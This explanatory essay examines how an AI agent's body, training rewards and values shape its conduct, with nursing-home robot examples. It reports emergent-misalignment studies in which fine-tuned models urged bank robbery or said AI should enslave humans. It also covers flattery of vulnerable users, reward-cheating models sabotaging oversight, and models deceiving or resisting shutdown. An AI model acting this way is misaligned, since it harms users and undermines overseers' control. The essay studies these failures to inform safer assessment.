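The agents learned to behave as expected from this arithmetic. Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps that ended early if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row. Possessors with no coupling rarely passed food, even when they could observe the partner's energy. Coupled possessors kept both agents supplied with energy. Those that could see the partner's energy passed food mainly when it was low, while those that could not see it passed food very often and gave the partner more than it needed. Sharing also depended on coupling in two larger environments where agents had to move around and carry the food.

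So neither having needs nor knowing about another's needs was enough to produce care. The agents shared because of a term the researchers put into the drive. The same term would make an agent with no needs of its own pass the food, since feeding the partner would be the only way to lower its drive. Vulnerability therefore explains little of the sharing, at least in this game.

The result is weaker evidence against the longer argument about keeping partners alive, because a well-fed possessor had no further reward to gain when its partner's starvation ended the game for both agents. Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind agents that would lose valuable future options if a partner died. They cite another simulation, by other researchers, in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action to let a pet move about more. Nobody had told the agent to help the pet, but its representation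 of the world included the pet's states.

Yoshida and Man also tried a version in which the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, a set of five numbers. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same rule to the partner. People often read one another this way, and it worked here because the researchers had given both agents the same link between energy and expression. A meal robot using this method would misread a resident's face, because what its own display shows when its battery is low is unrelated to how a hungry person looks. It would have to learn human expressions from people instead.

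### Moral emotions and the company a robot keeps

A robot could have something like guilt, pride and compassion and still not have human morality. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) describes how such emotions might work in a machine. The robot's simulated physiology, with hormones and variables it must keep within limits, would make some things good or bad for it. Hope would be the expectation of a good event, and fear the expectation of a bad one. Pride would be the expectation of praise, and shame the expectation of contempt or ridicule.

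The robot would learn much of its morality by watching. If it saw one person hit another and heard the victim cry out, it would lower the value it gives to hitting, just as if it had thrown the punch itself. It would also need to work out who caused the harm and what each person was trying to do. The article is an outline, and no robot in it has all these abilities. It follows the group's earlier work on robots with simulated hormones and cites systems that detect facial expressions or tones of voice. *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics* (Pitti, 2018) similarly proposes that robots should learn ethics through their bodies and their dealings with people instead of following coded rules, but reports no test.

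Suppose the staff at the nursing home laugh whenever someone imitates a confused resident, and the resident does not seem to mind. A robot that learns from visible reactions would expect approval for imitating residents. It would have pride and shame, both learned from people, yet it would do something most people consider cruel. Balkenius and colleagues accept that a robot's morality will depend on where it spends its formative years, and they ask how good a model people are. They also doubt that a first robot of this kind could learn why raising a flag upside down offends people, because the offence comes from what the flag stands for and nobody cries out in pain.

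Children also learn from bad company, but they have inherited capacities, including the capacity for care that Sarma and Hay describe in mammals, that may help them resist some of what they learn. The robot has only the capacities its designers gave it. Emotions let a machine learn moral lessons and act on them, but the lessons have to come from somewhere else.

### Pictures, words and gut feelings

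Language models have no bodies, so comparing their judgements with people's can show how much of human judgement text preserves. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared how people and models respond to photographs. The 511 human participants, all Japanese speakers, each saw about 18 of 347 images and together gave 9,192 sets of ratings. They rated each image's beauty from 1 to 9, chose the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32, and clicked on a drawing of a body to show where they felt something. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, leading models in mid-2025 that newer ones have since replaced, answered similar questions.

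The models' beauty ratings were easy to predict from people's. Across the images, the line that best fitted the averages was

model average = 0.97 × human average + 1.36

so a picture that people rated 5 would get about 6.2 from the models. On average, a person's rating was closer to the models' than to another individual's, which would make the models' excess disagreement negative. It was closest of all to the human average. The models were good at estimating what people in general would say, which is different from having one person's taste.

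The emotions that people and models associated with pictures also matched in many cases. Both associated beautiful pictures with joy and satisfaction, and ugly ones with disgust. But only the models strongly associated beauty with awe. Abe and colleagues suggest that people tend to connect awe with fear, while the models may have picked up its link with beauty from texts about art.

The models differed most from people in the bodily sensations they reported. People who found a picture beautiful tended to report more sensation in the upper abdomen, and beauty had no significant link with sensation anywhere else. The models showed no link between beauty and sensation in the upper abdomen, and many reported less sensation in the hands and feet for more beautiful pictures. People felt exciting pictures in the lower abdomen, but the models often reported sensation all over the body.

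Abe and colleagues think that text may be a poor record of interoception, the sense of what is going on inside one's own body. People differ in how well they notice these sensations and put them into words, and nobody else can check their reports. This would explain why the models could learn that sunsets are beautiful but not where people feel it. The difference could also come from the task, since people clicked on a drawing while the models gave numbers for seven parts of the body. Or developers may have trained it in. One of the principles Anthropic published for training Claude favoured answers that do not imply having a body. A model trained on it may have learned to talk differently about bodies, regardless of what it had learned from text.

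A 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion for words. According to Abe and colleagues, it compared people's and language models' ratings of word concepts, and found that the models' ratings were less similar to people's on sensory and motor features than on others. A model may therefore represent a blanket as comforting without representing its texture quite as people do.

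These differences could matter for moral judgement, because some of it seems to depend on gut reactions. Cruz cites research suggesting that disgust, and even smells in the room, affect how wrong an action seems to people. A model with no sense of smell will not be swayed by smells, so its judgements might differ from people's in a way many would consider an improvement.

Neither study shows what a model values. Someone might save a painting from a fire without knowing where in the body people feel beauty, or leave it to burn despite rating it exactly as the public does. The models described pictures and words but did not have to give anything up for a beautiful thing, so their ratings do not show whether beauty would guide their choices. The studies also cannot show what a body would add, because people differ from language models in upbringing, ancestry and much else, and any of these might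 account for a gap. To isolate the effect of a body, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar agents with and without one.

### What to ask about an agent's body and surroundings

An assessor at the nursing home could first identify what the robot needs to keep working and who else needs it. If the robot and a resident's breathing machine share a socket, the assessor should watch what happens when both run low on power. The robot may detect that the resident is in trouble and still keep charging, as the uncoupled possessors kept eating. The assessor should therefore also ask the designers whether the robot's objective includes residents' welfare and, if so, how much weight that has against the robot's own charge.

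A robot that can't measure the temperature of soup may scald someone without being callous, and a better sensor may solve the problem. More sensors won't help if the robot can measure the temperature and serves the soup anyway. The assessor can tell these cases apart by giving the robot the missing information and repeating the test.

It also helps to list the kinds of damage that the robot can easily recover from and the residents cannot, such as falls, missed meals and wrong medicines. The robot is least likely to have learned caution about these from its own experience, so they deserve more tests than minor damage such as scratched paint. If the maker can copy the robot or restore it from a backup, the assessor should find out whether it takes more risks when it knows this. If the designers have instead given it a drive to preserve itself, someone should check that it lets the night staff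 switch it off.

The robot's earlier surroundings also matter. If it learned how to behave around people in a busy hospital, it may rush residents who have plenty of time to eat. The assessor therefore needs to know whose reactions it learned from and whether it is still learning from the people around it.

Many robots can now talk about themselves through a language model, and residents will ask this one whether it minds working nights. Its answer may come from human text or from training in how to talk about bodies, so the assessor has to let the battery run down while there are still meals to deliver to find out how a low battery affects the robot's choices.

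## How training gives an agent its own intuitions

Two robots with identical bodies can learn opposite habits if training rewards them differently, so an assessor needs to know what the trainers rewarded as well as what wheels and sensors a robot has. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning turns a history of rewards into a quick judgement.

### From rewards to a quick judgement

In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent does not work out what its actions will lead to. It stores a number for each kind of action and picks the action with the highest number. Suppose an office robot carries messages and sometimes finds the recipient on the phone. It stores a value, V, for interrupting. Each time it interrupts, it gets a reward, r, and moves V a little towards r:

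V becomes V + a(r − V)

The learning rate, a, sets how far V moves, and r − V is the difference between the reward the robot got and the value it had stored.

If a = 0.1 and V starts at 0, a reward of 1 from the robot's supervisor raises V to 0.1. A second reward raises it to 0.19, because V moves a tenth of the remaining distance of 0.9. After ten rewards V is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.65. Another robot in the same office has a supervisor who hates interruptions and gives it −1 each time. After ten punishments its V is about −0.65. If both robots give waiting a value of 0, the rewarded robot will interrupt and the punished one will wait.

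Both robots have the facts about the office right. They could agree on who is on the phone and how long the call will last, and still have opposite intuitions about interrupting it. Neither could find the reasons for its intuition in V, because V is a weighted average of past rewards and doesn't record who gave them or why.

A stored value can therefore persist after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the supervisor rewarded interruptions because the company was fighting a takeover and every message was urgent. The bid fails, messages are no longer urgent, and the supervisor starts giving −1 for each interruption. V falls from 0.65 to 0.49, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.08, and drops below zero only after the fifth punishment. If the supervisor instead stops giving rewards (r = 0), V shrinks by a tenth each time but never reaches zero, so the robot keeps interrupting. If training ended before the takeover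 bid failed, V stays at 0.65 permanently.

An avoidance can last even longer. The punished robot updates V only when it interrupts, and it has stopped interrupting, so V won't change even if the staff start to welcome interruptions. This is why designers often make an agent try random actions during training.

A model-based agent stores how its world works and uses that to predict what each action will lead to. If the robot had learned that interruptions speed up messages and that speed mattered because of the takeover bid, it could stop interrupting on the day the bid failed. Burr and Keeling describe the trade-off in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*. Building a model takes time and computation, while model-free learning is inflexible outside the settings where it took place. In their example, most people can play the video game *Frostbite* reasonably well within minutes,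 and someone who knows the game can switch at once to aiming for the lowest possible score. A system that has only learned which moves earn points would struggle to make that switch.

People also come to value things that no longer serve their original purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who drives to a shop only to buy groceries grows fond of the drive after a hundred trips, and misses it after moving to another city.

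### How people learn moral intuitions

Burr and Keeling suggest that human moral judgement combines both kinds of learning. They cite the psychologist Joshua Greene, who studied dilemmas in which killing one person saves five. People tend to accept the killing if it means pulling a lever from a distance, but a negative emotional response makes them reluctant to do it at close range. One explanation is that, since childhood, most of us have faced anger or tears when we hurt someone with our own hands, but seldom when we pulled a lever. The stored value of pushing someone would then stay low even in the rare case when a push saves lives.

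Burr and Keeling warn that the contrast between habit and deliberation does not correspond neatly to the one between model-free and model-based learning. They also think that moral concepts develop around inborn tendencies, such as a dislike of unfairness that other primates share. In the equation, this means that a person's V does not start at 0. If an agent starts with an aversion of −1 to some cruel act, and bad company rewards the act ten times, the aversion slows the learning but does not prevent it, and V ends at about 0.30 instead of 0.65.

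*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) gives general learning a larger role. Infants can do little for themselves, so they learn a great deal by watching, forming expectations and correcting them when they turn out wrong. By nine months they can tell what other people are trying to do. They also watch how adults treat third parties, and this influences whom they later imitate. By three or four, children question an authority's rule if they think it causes harm or is unfair, which would be hard to explain by rewards for obedience.

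Railton compares this with language. Some artificial systems have learned grammar by predicting text, without anyone programming the rules. He asks whether similar general-purpose learning could pick out what matters ethically in human interaction, and whether people's own intuitive judgements arise in much the same way. If so, a machine might acquire intuitions close to ours without having human feelings. He argues only that this is possible, and he adds that the system must also give other people's goals weight for their own sake, which prediction alone does not ensure.

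### Learning chess alone and learning from text

The office robot stores one number per action, but a system that faces millions of situations can't do that. It uses a neural network to estimate values, so a reward in one situation also changes its estimates for others that the network treats as similar. How many other estimates change depends on the concepts the network has formed.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, is a good test of whether those concepts resemble ours. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with the rules and no human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, published a study in *PNAS* of what it had learned. They recorded activity inside the network at successive stages of training and checked whether they could read human chess concepts from it using simple statistical models. They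 found many, including which side has more material (the total worth of its pieces), whether a king is in check, how safe the king is and how freely the pieces can move. Material became important early in training, and king safety and mobility later. AlphaZero had clearly come to represent much of what human players talk about, though being able to read a concept from the network does not prove that the program relies on it.

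In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then set them new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. The concepts have no names, and tend to combine familiar ideas in ways that strong players would not normally consider. Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the study suggests that people can learn some intuitions that are foreign to them.

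Chess favours convergence because all players have the same pieces and the same goal. AlphaZero's concepts therefore support the idea that a shared world produces shared concepts. Cruz made the same argument about scarce resources and colleagues. AlphaZero's concepts are not evidence about values, because DeepMind gave it its only goal.

Language models acquire human concepts differently, by learning to predict human text. To do this, they have to learn that people treat interrupting a phone call, talking through a film and jumping a queue as the same sort of thing. If trainers later punish a language model for one kind of rudeness, it may become more polite in many other situations. A network that had never learned from human text might not connect interrupting a phone call with jumping a queue.

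### The claim that training leaves unintended drives

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave capable agents with a tangle of drives that nobody chose. Their first example is the squirrel's urge to hide nuts for the winter, which spread much as the dislike of bitter berries did. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to have more offspring, but it would need concepts of winter, eating and mating. Natural selection could produce an instinct much more easily, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive before any of them had a brain capable of such planning.

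Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in whatever direction improves its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, too, tends to settle on whatever produces better behaviour most easily, including drives that the developers did not intend. In their example, developers wanted models that help people, but they often rewarded answers that flattered the user, and the models acquired something like an impulse to flatter. This impulse persists even when the user is at risk of psychosis and praise is bad for them. The ratings could not prevent this, because they were equally consistent with helping people and with getting people to say they had been helped.

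A drive of this kind may serve its purpose until circumstances change. The taste for sugar once led people to nourishing food, but now the tastiest foods in the shops are bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect artificial agents' drives to diverge further from what their trainers wanted in the same way, as the agents become more intelligent and gain new options. They think the agents would end up pursuing goals that look pointless to us, and would be powerful enough to destroy us as a side effect.

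In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on human text need not give an AI human drives, because a system doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, or be friendly to imitate a friend. They add that the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, had no room for a complete guide to seeming friendly, so it was simpler for natural selection to make some people real friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly and can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns. Even if developers trained a network in a replica of our ancestors' world, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to learn other ways of getting along with people.

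*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders can choose not to breed from puppies that bite, and developers can test a model in new situations and train it again. Natural selection could not look ahead in this way. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because breeding can have harmful side effects, as when breeders selected pugs for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

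### Carlsmith's replies

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith takes the claim about strange drives seriously but doubts that it is true of today's methods. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic and says he speaks only for himself.

Carlsmith points out that a language model learns what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harm before its trainers start to reward it, so those concepts can shape its motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made people want to spread their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently. He grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and claims only that early understanding makes a human-like motive more likely.

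Yudkowsky and Soares's own premise supports him. If gradient descent uses whatever is easiest, it should often use a concept the network already has rather than create a strange new drive. But the network also has the concept of pleasing someone, which fits the ratings at least as well as helpfulness does. So concepts learned early make a model's drives more likely to be ones we recognise, whether or not its developers wanted them.

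Carlsmith also thinks that people who worry about alignment often count only the evidence that supports their worry. When Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved badly, they took it as a sign that alignment is hard, but they did not take the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easy. He is right that if bad behavior in new situations raises the probability of strange drives, good behavior must lower it.

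How much good conduct should lower the probability that an agent has strange drives depends on how an agent with such drives would behave. Suppose an assessor thinks an agent's drives are equally likely to be strange or human-like, and expects good conduct in 90% of new situations if they are strange and 99% if they are human-like. A single bad result would raise her probability of strange drives from 50% to 91%. A single good result would lower it only to 48%, and ten good results in separate situations would lower it to 28%. But if she thinks strange drives would show only once the agent could escape human control, she should expect good conduct until then in either case, and even a thousand good results would barely change her estimate. Carlsmith and the two authors disagree mainly about whether the cases seen so far resemble the ones that matter.

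His remaining reply is that he would judge whether an agent is "alien" by the behaviour of the whole system. Human behaviour also comes from a tangle of heuristics, so an agent is not alien just because it has one, or because its tangle works differently inside. An image classifier, for example, may make mistakes on doctored pictures that no person would make, and still sort photographs of cats well enough to be useful. He adds that when today's models deceive people or resist being switched off, they mostly do so for reasons we can understand, such as finishing a task.

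Judging a system by its behaviour is sensible when we can see the relevant behaviour. The classifier's users can look at its mistakes, and mislabelling a cat does little harm, but an agent's worst mistake may come in a situation that nobody has tested. Carlsmith himself thinks it quite plausible that we would find today's models' motives strange if we understood them properly, and that relying on such motives in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

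### Emergent misalignment

Several experiments have examined what can happen when trainers reward one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known one in *Nature* in January 2026, after an earlier version in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which means they gave it a short extra round of training on chosen examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with code that contained security flaws.

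After GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code, it also began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes gave violent advice, and when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes said that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. Nature Asia (2026), the publisher's regional site, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Nature Asia also reports that the effect appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba Cloud.

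Betley and colleagues also tried a version in which the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was still insecure, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. So what the model learned depended on whether giving the user insecure code was a betrayal or an honest answer to a request.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o answer thousands of questions on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they made separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user wanted money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly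 wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, as in the office robot's equation, and doesn't describe a character to imitate. But the model became misaligned well beyond the subject it was trained on, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on a character such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues conclude that general bad conduct is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

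To find that representation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many components called features. They compared which features were active before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened individual features to see how the model's answers changed. One feature controlled misalignment more than any other. The texts that activated it most strongly were mainly quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

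Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this on four smaller models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, or on good answers from the same field. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times per question, and had another model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies between 16.7% and 35% of the time. The highest rate for any model trained on good answers was 0.42%, or one reply in 240.

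Vetter and colleagues then searched a sample of a million web documents for writing that activates the features responsible. The writing they found featured villainous characters, domination and scornful irony, and often came from opinion blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. The models' training data are not public, so nobody knows whether they contained these documents, but they probably contained many like them.

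Fine-tuning on the human documents, however, mostly made the model incoherent and did not reliably make it misaligned. When another model used the same documents as seeds for new questions and answers, fine-tuning on those produced up to 10.4% misaligned replies, and the model stayed largely coherent. Randomly chosen seeds produced 4.0% in the comparable test. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a model learns a villainous character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning leads it to adopt that character as the assistant. Their experiment does not show whether this is caused by the question-and-answer format or by something about model-written text.

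The exact rates are less reliable than the contrast with the controls. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. In the research it cites, the measure also did not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper treats the cause of the spread as an open question. The test questions are few and designed to bring out bad answers, so a rate of 20% does not mean that one in five ordinary conversations would go wrong.

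### Which side the experiments help

Emergent misalignment supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one important point, that training can leave an agent with drives its trainers did not intend. Someone who knew only that a model had been trained on bad car maintenance advice would be unlikely to predict that it would suggest robbing a bank.

But the drive itself looks recognisably human. Giving bad medical advice, writing insecure code and robbing a bank have little in common except that an untrustworthy person might do any of them, and the models appear to have generalised from that similarity. The computer-security class example supports this, because the model's conduct depended on a difference in intention that people also care about. This fits Carlsmith's claim that human concepts structure what models learn. Human-like drives are not necessarily good, though, since the villains also came from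 human writing.

Good behaviour also spread easily. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code copy on secure code, its misaligned answers almost disappeared after 35 training steps of four examples each. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the copy retrained on health advice recovered less fully in its coding than in its general behaviour, and remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code.

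These results come from training sets that researchers filled with bad answers, which a sensible developer would not do on purpose. In a more realistic case, Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks to collect its reward. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. This case is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because a model can learn to cheat from a poorly designed reward without anyone intending it.

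### What to find out about an agent's training

An assessor should ask who rewarded the agent, what they were told to reward, and whether the reasons for those instructions still apply. If the office robot learned during a takeover, the assessor should also test it during a quiet week. An agent trained on users' ratings should be tested on cases where the helpful answer is unwelcome, such as telling the author of a bad business plan not to borrow money for it. The assessor should also ask whether the agent still learns after deployment. If it doesn't, punishing it for a bad habit will have no effect, and someone will have to retrain it.

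Knowing what the agent had learned before its rewards began helps an assessor predict where a lesson will spread. A system that started from human text has probably sorted actions into human categories, so a lesson about one action may spread to others that people group with it. The assessor can test those actions first. If the system learned without human examples, as AlphaZero did, she has less idea where a lesson will have spread and may need experts to study its choices in detail, as the grandmasters did.

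A model should be tested again after any fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning covers a single subject and the original model passed every test. A garage that fine-tunes a model on repair manuals should ask it about money and medicine as well as brakes. The garage can also train another copy on answers that a mechanic has checked. If only the copy trained on unchecked answers gives bad advice about money, those answers are probably the cause.

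Whether a model becomes misaligned depends partly on the share of bad examples in its training. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only once three-quarters of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still passed the misalignment test. A developer who can see the network's internal activity may therefore notice a problem that they would not find by questioning the model.

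Developers should also keep copies of a model from different stages of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases stopping earlier avoided emergent misalignment altogether while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the task. Medical advice was an exception, because the misalignment appeared early, as the model learned the skill. Only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so developers should still check whether a model that passes a test for malice is truthful.

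## Whether unfamiliar values make choices harder to predict

An assessor who knows how developers trained an agent knows where to look for odd habits, but she still has to predict what the agent will do next. People often predict one another's choices, but their usual method works only if the other mind is similar to their own. This is the main reason to think that an agent with unfamiliar values would be harder to predict.

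### Using one's own mind as a model

According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s, people can predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation. For example, a man who hears that his friend has missed the last train home might imagine missing it himself, notice that he would look for a taxi or ring someone with a spare bed, and expect her to do much the same. He can make this prediction without a theory of how stranded travellers behave.

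A man can predict his friend's choice by simulation, imagining himself in her place, without knowing how minds work, as long as his own works like hers. If he knows that she hates taxis, he can correct for that. But if she cared about something he had never cared about, he would not know what to correct, and his prediction would still feel right to him. Every observer who simulates an agent with unfamiliar values has this problem.

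People seem to use themselves as a model for machines. *Position* (2024) cites research by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who hold that we guess about unknown agents from what we know about ourselves or people in general. It adds that both AI experts and laypeople are prone to this.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment on the same tendency. People predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems when told to act for a human user. The researchers compared the average prediction, P, with the model's average choice, M, and people's own average choice, H:

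r = 1 − |P − M| / (|P − M| + |P − H|)

The result, r, is 1 if the predictions match the model's choices and 0 if they match people's own. For example, if people chose 40, the model chose 70, and people predicted that it would choose 46, r would be 1 − 24/30, or 0.2. The actual predictions were substantially closer to people's own choices than to the model's, so people expected GPT-4o to be more like them than it was. They might still have been able to learn to predict it from its past choices.

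### Other ways to predict an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances an observer can take to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, she reasons from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, she treats it as an agent with beliefs and goals, and expects it to do what makes sense given those.

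There are at least three ways to predict what a robot that carries meals in a nursing home will do. An engineer can tell from the battery's chemistry when the motor will stop. A technician who has read the manual knows that the robot goes to its charger when its battery falls to 20%. A nurse who hasn't read the manual can see that the robot is trying to reach room 12 and that a trolley is blocking the corridor, so she expects it to go round.

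To predict a robot's choices, a nurse needs to know its goal, but she doesn't need to share it. No human wants only paperclips, but anyone who knows that an agent does can predict that it will accept free steel. The intentional stance (predicting an agent's choices from its beliefs and goals) works less well if the agent's preferences are inconsistent, because no single goal then explains its choices.

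Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that we can explain an agent's action both by the mechanism that produced it and by the agent's reasons. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. Its owner knows the program and could, with enough time and computing power, work out whatever the robot will do. But the owner can also ask the robot, which answers that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to stay away from water. From this, the owner can guess that it won't wash the windows either. This works only if the robot acted on the reason it gave, and a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

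The design stance is of limited use with language models, because developers design the training and not the rules the model learns from it. An assessor usually has to rely on the agent's past behavior and on what she can infer about its goals.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Deep Blue, the program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov, to show why an outcome can be easier to predict than the choices that lead to it. Deep Blue's programmers were not world champions, so it could not have beaten Kasparov if they had just stored a move they thought was good for every position. They had to give up predicting its individual moves, but they still had good reason to expect that those moves would lead to winning positions.

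Observers could expect Deep Blue to win at chess because they knew that winning was its goal and that it played well. Both conditions can hold for an agent without human values. But an observer who doesn't know a capable agent's goal can't predict even the outcome. She can only expect the agent to do things that serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on.

Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict only part of the outcome. Chess has a fixed board and a clear definition of winning, but an agent told to keep a shop's customers happy might do it by giving away the stock. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe. They doubt that any other kind of guarantee is possible for a general intelligence facing unforeseen problems. Engineers would have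 to verify what the system is trying to do, because they could not check its behaviour in every setting.

### A human-like agent and a strange one

Suppose an online shop tries out two agents that decide refund claims. Agent A has human-like values. It gives the verdict most people would give on 80% of claims, and the opposite verdict on the other 20%, which are random. Agent B refunds every item that weighs less than a kilogram and refuses every other claim, whatever the customer's reason. Assume most people would approve half the claims, and that an item's weight has nothing to do with whether the customer deserves a refund.

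An observer who judges each claim as most people would, and expects the agent to agree, will be right about A 80% of the time but about B only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The argument from simulation is therefore correct for this observer.

Another observer ignores fairness and studies past decisions. He still can't predict A's choices more than 80% of the time, because A's departures follow no pattern. B's record is much more useful. Suppose he considers B's actual rule along with 1,000 wrong ones, each of which has a 50% chance of agreeing with B on any given claim. After 10 claims, about one wrong rule still fits the record (1,000 × 0.5<sup>10</sup>), and after 20 there is almost certainly none. From then on he predicts B perfectly.

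But some wrong rules agree with the right one because of a regularity in the past cases. In this shop, light items have always gone by post and heavy ones by courier, so "refund light items" and "refund posted items" both fit every past decision. More decisions of the same kind, however many, would not show which rule is right. Then a customer in a hurry has a light item sent by courier and asks for a refund. Under the first rule B will pay, and under the second it will refuse, but the past decisions can't show which to expect.

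| How the observer predicts | Right about A | Right about B |
|---|---|---|
| From his or her own judgement | 80% | 50% |
| From a long record | 80% | 100% |
| From a long record, light item sent by courier | 80% | 50% |

The bottom figure for A is based on the assumption that A's likeness to people extends to the new kind of claim. The bottom figure for B applies only once, because B's first answer shows which rule it follows, and the observer can then predict it perfectly again. A single wrong guess about a refund costs the shop little, but if B were choosing doses of medicine, its choice in the first unfamiliar case could kill someone.

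The number of times A departs from the majority verdict is easy to predict. Out of 1,000 claims it will do so about 200 times, and in 95% of such batches the number will be between 175 and 225. The shop can budget for these mistakes, but it can't tell any particular customer what to expect.

### Steady and erratic error

A similar distinction applies when agents give numbers. Suppose two agents rate how urgent complaints are on a 100-point scale. The steady agent is always 3 points too high. The erratic agent is 3 points too high or 3 points too low, at random. Both have a mean squared error of 9, which divides into two parts:

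mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the agent's average answer to the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their average. The steady agent has a bias of 3 and no variance, so an observer who has noticed the pattern can predict its ratings exactly by adding 3 to the right answer. The erratic agent has no bias and a variance of 9, and even the best guess about its next rating will miss by 3 points.

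Steady error can do more harm than erratic error if nobody notices it. Over 100 complaints, the steady agent's ratings total 300 points too many, while the erratic agent's errors mostly cancel, so its total is off by only about 30. But once someone notices the steady error, they can correct it by subtracting 3 from each rating.

An unfamiliar value, like a bias, shifts an agent's choices in a consistent direction. If an agent always puts speed above politeness, its choices will differ from what people want in a consistent way, and observers can learn to expect those differences.

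### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this division to the mistakes of language models. They measured what share of a model's error comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

On this scale, 0 means a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and since surpassed by newer models. The tests consisted of multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

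The software problems were scored by recording which automatic tests the model's code passed. Suppose one test passes in 27 of 30 runs. With a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the correct score is always 1 and the model's average is 0.9. Bias² is then 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 90%. If the test passes in only 3 of 30 runs, bias² is 0.81 and variance is still 0.09, so error-incoherence is 10%.

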